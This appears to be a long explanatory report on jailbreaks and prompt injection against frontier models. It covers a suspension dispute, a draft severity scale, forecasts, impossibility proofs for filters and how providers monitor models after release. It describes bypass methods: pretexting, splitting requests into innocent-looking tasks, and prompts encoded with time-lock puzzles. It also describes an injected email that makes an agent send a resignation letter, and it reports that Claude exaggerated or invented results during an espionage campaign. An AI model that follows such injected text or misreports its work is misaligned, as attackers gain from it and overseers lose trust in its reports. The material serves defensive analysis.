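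Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, so moderately successful attacks tend to be minor jailbreaks that reach only material in the margin. The margin does not protect against a technique that can make the most harmful requests look innocent.

On 30 June Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. This fits most of what Amazon found, since other models could find the same flaws and fixing known flaws is benign. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, since Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic seems to have treated the demonstration as minor because every other model it tested could write the same code, and because its definition of a minor jailbreak allows some ambiguous behaviour.

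A larger margin also creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 could find the reported flaws without any bypass, so nobody would call that a jailbreak. Fable 5 refused one version of the request, so getting the same result from it became a security incident. A company that blocks more harmless requests may receive more reports of bypasses even if its model is safer.

### The return and its cost

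On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's involvement. According to the company, it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Very rarely, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

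The 99 per cent figure applies only to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new one. CAISI's favourable view of the old safeguards is more striking, because those safeguards were in place when the department ordered the suspension. It suggests that the government's technical experts did not think the bypass proved that the safeguards as a whole had failed. However, it was Anthropic that published their conclusion, and CAISI's own reasoning may have been more qualified.

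The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

Moussouris welcomed the model's return but thought the fix was slowing down defenders, as she had warned. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, so every false positive sends a defender to a weaker model. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models instead. She also expects other US companies to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar treatment.

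Her argument is strongest for flaws that many models can find, because blocking Fable 5 then hinders defenders and barely slows attackers. It is weaker for flaws that only Fable 5 can find, because blocking it also delays attackers, who can't get that help elsewhere, at least for a while. How much the new classifier hinders legitimate work overall depends on how many ordinary requests it blocks and how much worse Opus 4.8 is at them, and neither side has published those numbers.

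### A scale for severity

Software security already has a common way to grade flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft an equivalent for jailbreaks. The early draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

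The level depends on four scores. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A technique scores highest here if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and its misuse would have severe consequences. It scores lower if many of its outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for, and a technique limited to one vulnerability scores zero.

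The other two scores concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponization measures how little work and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

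If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Graders may raise that level at their discretion but never lower it. They may raise it if, for example, a single output is dangerous enough by itself to justify a higher level, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or the jailbreak combines with other unfixed jailbreaks in a way that makes them all worse.

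Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free logging tool built into a huge number of programs, and the flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines one jailbroken model that finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can, and another that finds it today.

Suppose the jailbreak works on the first try but finds only this flaw, and that the person who discovers it reports it in confidence. The draft rules would then give roughly these results:

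| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because no other tool can find the flaw | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | Zero, because it works on one vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | High, because it works on the first try | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Zero, because the reporter keeps it confidential | Not scored |
| Level | Set by the total, with good reason to raise it | CJS-0 |

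The model's output is the same at both dates, but by the second date attackers no longer need it. The 2021 case also shows why graders need discretion. Two of its four scores are zero, which holds down the total, even though the model found a critical new flaw in software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic gives this kind of discovery as an example of when to raise the level.

The rule against lowering a level applies only within a single assessment. A later assessment starts again with the tools available at that time, so the fall to CJS-0 doesn't break the rule.

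By the same reasoning, based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon finding would rate CJS-0, since weaker models could reproduce everything in the report. An official who thought the technique would work on harder code would score its capability gain higher. Using the scale in June would have made it clear that the two sides disagreed about one measurable question, though it would not have settled the dispute. Testing the technique on harder code could help answer that question.

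### Objections to the scale

The most obvious problem is that Anthropic would be rating the severity of its own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Barton-Cooper had reported jailbreaks to AI companies himself. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, adds that in its experience companies listen to reports but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are.

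A company that wants a low grade can simply give low scores, so the rule that discretion can only raise a level offers less protection than it seems to. Capability gain matters most, because a zero on it ends the process regardless of the other scores. It also requires the most judgement, because someone must choose which other tools to compare with and how hard a task to test.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless support the CJS scale, because a published rubric lets outsiders see how a developer reached its grade. They want independent experts to hear appeals. If a company overrides an expert, they think its leadership should have to approve the decision and its published statistics should include it. In the longer term, they want a third party to do the grading. Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5 allows some outside checking, because participants don't have to sign a confidentiality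 agreement and may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with the company.

CNAS would instead have CAISI and the National Security Agency assess jailbreaks by reproducing each attack, trying variations and testing it on models from across the industry. This would help answer the question Anthropic's tests left open. The CNAS scheme also has four axes, three of which resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people could obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task, which matters in cybersecurity because a real attack usually takes many steps.

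Government graders would have less reason to protect a company's reputation, but they might have other interests. Warner criticised the government for acting without clear rules or consistent standards in the suspension. Publishing the scores and the tests behind them would help with either kind of grader.

Measuring capability gain against what other tools can do creates another difficulty. If a competitor releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe. This is a sensible way to measure the extra harm from one jailbreak, since an attacker would use the less protected model instead. But if several companies release equally capable and poorly protected models, each can correctly say that its own jailbreaks add little, even though attackers have access to all of them.

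Adding the scores also has drawbacks. A jailbreak that gives attackers only slightly more capability can get a high total if it is broad, easy to use and public, while a much more dangerous one can start with a low total because few people know about it. If somebody leaked the more dangerous jailbreak, it could suddenly become far more serious, and graders would have to update its score quickly.

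### A withheld jailbreak and a later scale

On 24 July 2026 Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found a universal jailbreak but withheld the technique. Withholding it reduces the risk but makes the claim harder to assess. If the claim is true, the jailbreak would score high for breadth, and low for discoverability until someone else learned of it. Other people can't measure its capability gain without reproducing it, and Pliny's June claim included answers that Anthropic says a different model wrote.

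FAR.AI published its results five days later, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists Fable 5 among the models that withstood the attacks. This doesn't refute Pliny's claim, because FAR.AI tested only attacks it had prepared in advance.

Work on a common scale has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would make companies' grades easier to compare, but if each company still grades jailbreaks of its own models, it will have the same incentive to score them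 low.

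## What experts expect

Nearly every specialist who has published a view expects more jailbreaks. Companies that are drafting a common scale for grading them evidently do too. Specialists disagree more about how much this matters.

### Testers and developers

Davies, whose team at UK AISI specialises in attacking models, said in December 2025 that the field was "a long way from cracking it". He expects attacks to grow more complex, at least on subjects where determined people keep trying. He bases this on two years of work with most of the leading companies, in which his team found a more sophisticated attack each time defences improved. That experience is a good basis for predicting what skilled attackers will manage over the next year or two, but a weaker one for predicting what ordinary criminals will do, since they have less time and skill than a government team.

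Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It therefore aims to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to produce, and detect and shut down the attacks that succeed. It was contesting the suspension of Claude Fable 5 at the time, so it had an obvious interest in persuading people that no model is perfect. But it says it had made the same point at the model's launch, when the admission was less convenient. Its forecast does not rule out a better method later.

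The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, describes defending against jailbreaks as a "cat and mouse" game because developers need an example of a failure before they can train a model against it. The review finds that resistance to the best available attack, rather than the average one, has improved slowly.

An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), noted that success rates for prompt injection were falling, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. If attempts were independent, each would have succeeded about 7 per cent of the time. The models tested are now more than a year old, so these results are better evidence of the trend than of how the newest models perform.

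### The hope that smarter models would resist

Some earlier forecasts were much more optimistic. According to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), safety researchers had often assumed that models would naturally become robust as they became more capable. Davies remembers people expecting that a slightly smarter model would understand the situation well enough to refuse. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (July 2024) still tested the hope that larger models, with some safety training before release, would be substantially harder to attack.

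FAR.AI already had a counterexample in 2023, from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Go should have been a hard case for an attacker, because Go programs are built to withstand opponents, but KataGo had a weakness that normal play did not expose.

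Language models have so far followed the same pattern. UK AISI found only a very weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' spending on classifiers and training.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers. They suggest that handwritten prompts may stop working once the target is more capable than the attacker. Success would then depend on the capability gap between the two, and a person working alone would fall behind as models improve.

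An attacker with access to a strong model would not fall behind so easily, and Hagendorff and colleagues showed that ordinary reasoning models can already run an attack. A widening gap would also make safety tests harder to interpret, since finding no weakness could mean either that the model was secure or that the human testers were no longer good enough to find one.

### Prompt injection

The gloomiest forecasts concern prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. In SQL injection, an old attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it completely with "parameterised queries", which separate the command from the user's input so that the database never runs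 the input as a command.

David C argues that such a fix can't be built into a language model, because the model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts the next token from all of it. Training can teach the model to favour the developer's instructions, and labels can mark the email as data, but both only add a distinction that isn't inherent in the technology. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated".

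He advises limiting what a deceived model can do. A model that reads email from strangers, for instance, should not have tools that its owner wouldn't hand to a stranger. He writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of the years around 2010, when SQL injection peaked because many websites depended on databases without protecting them.

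Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached nearly the same conclusion about Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compares it to scams that target people. The company is more hopeful about making attacks expensive to carry out.

OpenAI bases that hope on an AI attacker that it trained to find injections before criminals do. The attacker drafts an injection, sees in a simulator how the agent would react, including reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, then revises the draft and tries again. In one case it planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attacker also found strategies that human red-teamers had missed. OpenAI retrained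 the agent against the new attacks, but its post doesn't give success rates from before and after the retraining, so it doesn't show how much harder Atlas became to attack.

These forecasts apply only partly to jailbreaks. A jailbreaker is a user with a right to instruct the model, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not help. The model would still have to judge whether the request was acceptable. David C's remedy of taking away an agent's tools limits the damage from an injection, but it works less well against jailbreaks. When the harm lies in the answer itself, such as instructions for a weapon, there may be no tool to take away.

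### Forecasts with numbers

Few people have put probabilities on any of this. FAR.AI's researchers gave subjective estimates in their 2023 essay. Two other sets of estimates come from Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. The 2024 market *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* had 95 traders. *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, which uses a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, had seven.

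| Forecast | Probability | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI | 20% | Open, with no deadline |
| They solve it only afterwards | 45% | Open, with no deadline |
| They never solve it | 35% | Open, with no deadline |
| Jailbreaks "solved in principle" by the end of 2024 | 4% | Did not happen |
| A leading open-weight system reliably withstands jailbreaks and prompt injection by 1 January 2026 | 22% | Did not happen |
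| The same by 1 January 2027 | 51% | Very unlikely |
| The same by 1 January 2028, 2029 and 2030 | 57%, 76% and 83% | Open |

FAR.AI would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still trick one into a somewhat bad trade. Despite this low standard, its researchers thought a solution was more likely than not to come late or never, mainly because a decade of work on protecting image classifiers had brought only modest progress. They also considered it possible that a sudden breakthrough would come, or that defences would improve steadily alongside capabilities. Their forecast will be hard to score because people would first have to agree on when transformative AI had arrived.

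The 2024 market began with a prediction by an expert known as davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In June 2024 he expected jailbreaks to be solved by December, citing a new defence called Circuit Breakers. The market would resolve "yes" only if three respected experts publicly declared that someone had solved jailbreaks in principle, meaning that a developer could offer a dangerous model to the public and reliably expect users not to get at its dangerous abilities.

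His view had some early support. Three models that used the method were still unbroken partway through a Gray Swan competition with about 500 registrants, although a commenter on the market noted that models of this kind also refused to explain how to grow roses. The following year, Nasr and colleagues attacked Circuit Breakers with methods designed to defeat it and succeeded every time. The traders' forecast was much closer than davidad's, although they could keep adjusting their price as the deadline approached.

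The standard in Carlini's question is demanding but doesn't require perfection. A system "reliably withstands" attacks if it has been out for a while, no research paper shows how to break it, and people generally agree that breaking it is hard. He counts Linux, the Chrome browser and PDF viewers as software that already meets this standard. The second deadline is less than a month away, and the open-weight models that FAR.AI tested in 2026 are far from meeting the standard. Simple attacks worked almost every time on Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

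Seven people betting small amounts of play money are not an expert panel, and a larger group seems to have been more sceptical. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer about 30 questions on what AI would do by 2027 and 2030. Carlini (2025) reviewed the answers and found respondents pessimistic about progress on what appears to be this question. One person replied only "pliny", the name of a well-known jailbreaker. Carlini tended to agree with the pessimists, but he also found that respondents were badly overconfident in general. On one question about programming contests, they gave ranges they were supposed to be 90 per cent sure of, but the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right.

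Expert polls are just as scarce. For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers, most of whom he met at a machine-learning conference, what was the worst result of prompt injection they expected that year. Twelve named malicious code and eleven named the theft of private data. Several expected little harm, and one guessed that the damage would be less than $10 million by the end of the year. Only one person mentioned defences, and Jagielski infers that the respondents assumed nobody would have a complete solution in 2025. The December statements from the National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI support this view. He adds that the worst attack of a year will probably hit a poorly defended system, so the answers are weak evidence about the best defences.

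### What a scorable question would need

Most of these questions leave too much to the judge's discretion. Traders on the 2024 market debated whether a company would have "solved" jailbreaks if it banned everyone who tried one, and they had to agree that a model which refuses everything shouldn't count. The market's creator, who was also its judge, had bet on "yes" and put himself on the list of experts whose endorsement would count, though he offered to sell his shares.

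A better question would specify the kind of request, the effort allowed, the layers of defence tested, the deadline and who judges the result. One example is "By 31 December 2027, will UK AISI report spending at least 100 expert hours on a publicly available model, with all its safeguards on, without finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse?" This question would also need a minimum standard of helpfulness and a rule for what happens if the institute doesn't run such a test.

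Forecasters could then compare their records with a Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The 22 per cent forecast in the table scores about 0.05. If no open-weight system meets the standard by New Year, the 51 per cent forecast will score 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50 per cent. Two scores from one thinly traded market are very little evidence of anyone's skill, so a useful record would need dozens of such questions.

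### Why a filter cannot be perfect

Theorists have instead tried to prove that no filter can catch everything. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can determine, from a program's code alone, whether the program will behave in a particular way. A filter that had to block every malicious program would need such a method. The researchers concede that the theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. Antivirus makers still face a practical version of the problem.

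Their second argument covers texts of limited length and depends on three premises. The model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user chooses. The user may know how to undo the rule, while the filter has no information about which rule is in use. A disguised text still counts as forbidden if its reader can recover the forbidden original.

Suppose two friends agree that "the roses arrive on Tuesday" stands for a forbidden message. Nothing in the sentence shows whether it is about flowers. The friends could have picked any other sentence, so a filter that must be certain of stopping them has to block every sentence. In general, if a filter permits some texts and forbids others, some rule turns a forbidden text into a permitted one, so under these premises the only consistent filters allow everything or block everything.

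The argument is sound, but it assumes that a filter reads only answers and must be certain about them. A real filter can also read the request, where the user may have to explain the rule, or it can block any answer it cannot interpret, though this would block some harmless answers too. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that models may fail to follow a complicated rule. They add that an attacker can ask for harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. This gets round any filter that judges each answer alone, though the attacker must know how the parts fit together. They conclude that providers should borrow from computer security by controlling access and monitoring users.

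Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to prove a result about filters that read prompts. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need supervision. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that a person can write quickly but that take a long time to solve, however many computers work on them at once. A standard one asks for the value of

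*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in a row. The puzzle's author knows the primes and can use them to shrink the exponent, which gives the same answer in far fewer steps.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. Software that generates text chooses randomly between possible words, and the attacker uses the encrypted request to determine those choices. The resulting prompt looks like any innocent one. The model works out the choices from the words, takes the time to solve the puzzle, and decrypts the request. The filter can't decrypt it because it doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

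This proves that such a model could exist, and Ball and colleagues described a theoretical one that looks for hidden messages and obeys them. They accept that it is contrived but reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real, as when a thief took more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016 through a flaw that experts had considered theoretical. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots behave like the model in the proof.

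Another of their theorems covers filters that check a model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. It applies where neither the filter nor the model can tell how harmful an answer is. That condition fits a complicated business plan with hidden bad effects much better than a bomb recipe.

Ball and colleagues' conclusion applies to filters that run outside the model and have no access to its internals. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers don't fully fit this description, because their first stage reads the model's internal activations. The theorem therefore shows neither that such a system must fail nor that it will withstand attacks.

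### When imperfect protection is enough

A proof that some bypass exists doesn't show how much it costs to find one. FAR.AI put the average price of a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and above $14,200 for Claude Fable 5, if one exists among attacks of the kind it tried. Both models are imperfect in the theorists' sense, but a fraudster who expects to make $1,000 from a jailbreak would pay for one on Grok 4.5 and not on Claude Fable 5.

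This protection is weaker when attackers share a jailbreak and its cost. If *N* people split a search that costs *C*, each of them profits if the jailbreak is worth more than *C*/*N* to them. Twenty fraudsters who split $14,200 would pay $710 each, and the search would be worthwhile again. A high price therefore protects best when the provider finds and fixes a jailbreak before it spreads.

The optimistic view is that companies can keep making models harder to jailbreak. Davies said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to jailbreak. If spending on defences produced that gain, more of it may produce another. Ordinary software offers a precedent. FAR.AI's 2023 essay observes that most major operating systems almost certainly contain serious undiscovered flaws, but that most attackers can't find one.

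Willison (2025) rejects this reasoning for prompt injection. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers apply them correctly, and he argues that no online activity involving a database would be safe if they worked only 99 per cent of the time. He is right when repeating an attack is free, because someone who puts the same hidden instruction in front of a million agents would still succeed 10,000 times against a defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts. The objection is weaker against a jailbreaker who pays for each attempt and may lose the account, unless a single success could be catastrophic.

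Defences may also look stronger than they are because the best attackers are waiting. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* makes this case with a simple model. An attacker who has found a jailbreak can use it now or save it for a more capable AI system. Waiting risks losing it, because the provider may fix the weakness in the meantime. If half of such jailbreaks stop working every *h* months, and each doubling of AI capability, which takes *τ* months, adds one unit to what a jailbreak is worth, the expected value of waiting Δ months is:

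value = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

For a half-life *h*, the attacker's best delay is *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or zero if that is negative. The essay sets *τ* at 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's measurements of how quickly AI systems are learning to complete longer tasks. With a half-life of a year, the best delay is about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value.

There is no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, but according to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. Other attackers have less reason to hoard. A thief who needs money this month won't wait, and an attacker with several jailbreaks can use the weaker ones now. In the essay's model, if jailbreaks had a half-life of less than about three months, attackers would do best to use them at once, which would give the provider a chance to catch them.

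## How people monitor a model after release

Using a jailbreak usually leaves a record with the provider. Monitoring after release means finding these records, working out who is behind them and acting on the findings. Software does the first search, and people take over when a flag needs interpreting.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Software examines what users write and their account activity. It includes classifiers, reasoning models, and simpler tools such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.

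Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier activity on the account. They need this context because a threat in a short story can use the same words as a threat against a neighbour. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI reserves its most thorough investigations for a small number of cases with signs of serious harm, and investigators use fixed criteria to rate the risk in these cases.

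Investigators also try to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Accounts that send nearly identical prompts within minutes of each other, for example, probably have the same owner. Looking at a person's conversations together also makes weak evidence much stronger. Suppose software flags 5 per cent of an attacker's conversations and 0.1 per cent of a harmless user's. If each person has 100 conversations and the flags are independent, 99.4 per cent of attackers will have at least one flag, but so will nearly one in ten harmless users. If the provider investigates only people with three or more flags, it will still find about 88 per cent of the attackers but investigate only about one in 6,700 harmless users.

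In practice, flags on the same account are not fully independent. A professional security tester may set off the same classifier every working day, so a count of flags alone would make the tester look like a criminal. This is one reason to have a person read the conversations before anyone bans the account.

When OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. For other violations, it can warn the user or limit what the account can do. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company considers how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. Users can appeal the decision.

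Banning a user does not stop others from exploiting the same weakness, so the provider also has to repair its safeguards, often by retraining a detector. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the analysis to update Claude's classifiers and the probes that read the model's internal activations. It had found the accounts through a mix of automated safeguards and human investigation.

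Banned users can also move to other platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform. An October 2025 edition describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. A provider that warns its competitors can therefore prevent harm that a ban alone would only move to another platform. The provider may also warn the victims. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people.

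### The arithmetic of review

How many people this takes depends mainly on how often the software is wrong about harmless conversations. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, the daily work is:

hours = (attacks × share caught + harmless conversations × share wrongly flagged) × 5/60

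This comes to about 840 hours a day, or 105 people each reading flags for eight hours without a break. Fewer than one flag in 100 is an attack.

The provider could instead put a second automated filter between the detector and the reviewers. If this filter keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and only 2 per cent of the false ones, three people can do the work:

| | First detector only | With second filter |
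|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the flags | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless conversations among the flags | about 10,000 | about 200 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 0.9% | 29% |
| Hours of review a day | about 840 | about 23 |
| Attacks that no reviewer sees | 10 | 19 |

The saving means missing nine attacks a day. That may be acceptable for petty fraud, but hardly for biological weapons, so a provider might exempt flags in the most dangerous subjects from the second filter. The filter also needs to use information that the first detector lacks, such as the account's history. Otherwise it will tend to repeat the first detector's mistakes, and 2 per cent would be optimistic.

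The review workload depends far more on the detector's false-positive rate than on the share of attacks it catches. Without the second filter, halving the false-positive rate would cut review time by more than 400 hours a day, while catching 99 per cent of attacks instead of 90 would add only 45 minutes. But if catching those nine extra attacks made the detector ten times as likely to flag a harmless conversation, review would take more than 8,000 hours a day.

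Reviewers could look for missed attacks by reading some of what the software discarded, but this is slow. In the example, they would find one attack in every 1,090 flags that the second filter threw out, which would take about 91 hours of reading. Among conversations that the first detector never flagged, only one in a million is an attack, and finding it would take about 83,000 hours. Reviewers can't realistically find these attacks by reading at random, so they need a lead, such as an odd pattern in an account, a complaint or a tip from another company.

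The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they read. If they recognised nine in ten, they would catch about 73 of the original 100, before allowing for fatigue.

### What the records cost in privacy

Investigators need stored records to follow a lead, so Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention policy with Claude Fable 5. The policy was a large change for businesses. According to Forrester's analysis *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, it covered both Anthropic's own services and other companies' platforms that offer the models. It overrode Anthropic's agreements to keep nothing, and customers could not opt out. Consumers noticed the change less because Anthropic already kept their conversations for a time. Anthropic admits that the policy harms its relations with customers. Firms in regulated industries found it especially difficult, so the company later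 worked with customers on the alternative in which their own staff handle the flags.

Nearly all of these records concern people who have done nothing wrong. In the example above, 30 days of storage would hold 300 million conversations, of which 3,000 were attacks. Anyone who stole the records would get the harmless conversations too. Human review intrudes in a different way, because a stranger reads what the user thought was private. A more accurate filter protects privacy as well as saving labour. Adding the second filter would cut the number of harmless conversations that reviewers read from 3.65 million a year to about 73,000.

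OpenAI limits what its reviewers can access, makes them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. These rules reduce the risk that a reviewer will misuse a conversation, but users still lose some privacy. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much harm the reviewers prevent, which is hard to measure.

How long a provider keeps records also determines what investigators can find. Thirty days of records is enough to reconstruct a week-long burst of hacking, but it may not be enough for a year-long propaganda campaign unless an early flag leads the provider to keep the relevant records for longer.

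### Reports from outside

Outsiders can report problems that the provider's software misses. OpenAI accepts reports from users who come across harmful output and says it tries to review them as quickly as possible, although it promises no deadline. Security researchers look for jailbreaks deliberately, sometimes for a bounty like the one Anthropic offered for its classifiers. Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes.

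Software makers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing. In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards. The practice doesn't fit jailbreaks perfectly, because they are often harder to fix completely than software bugs.

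A researcher who reports a jailbreak usually can't tell whether criminals already use it. A provider that has kept its users' conversations can check by searching the past month for the technique in the report, finding the accounts involved and investigating what they did with the answers.

Some reports are too urgent for a web form. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to set up direct points of contact with the Canadian police to get information to them quickly. Those contacts are mainly for warnings the company sends out. A line for incoming reports also needs staff to separate the urgent ones from the mistaken and malicious ones.

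### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

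The hackers got past Claude's training by falsely claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate by themselves, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers mostly chose targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

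The false story and the divided tasks got past safeguards that judged one request at a time, but they didn't hide the number of requests. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human hacker could type them. Anthropic reports that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. This wording suggests an automated alarm, but the company doesn't describe one.

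Anthropic's investigators then spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude to help analyse the records. Afterwards, the company improved its cyber classifiers and began working on detecting automated attacks earlier.

Investigators had to read the records carefully because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Claude's report of a successful theft was therefore weak evidence that one had happened, and the "handful" of break-ins includes only those investigators could confirm.

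Anthropic did not say how long the hackers had been at work before mid-September, but it concedes that they avoided notice for long enough to launch the campaign. The delay matters because each attack was fast. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, write a program to exploit it and get inside. In another, it took two to six hours to copy and sort a database. A reviewer who opened the case the next morning could have protected later targets, but not the one whose database the hackers had already copied.

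### Two influence operations

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian, which had used ChatGPT in covert propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

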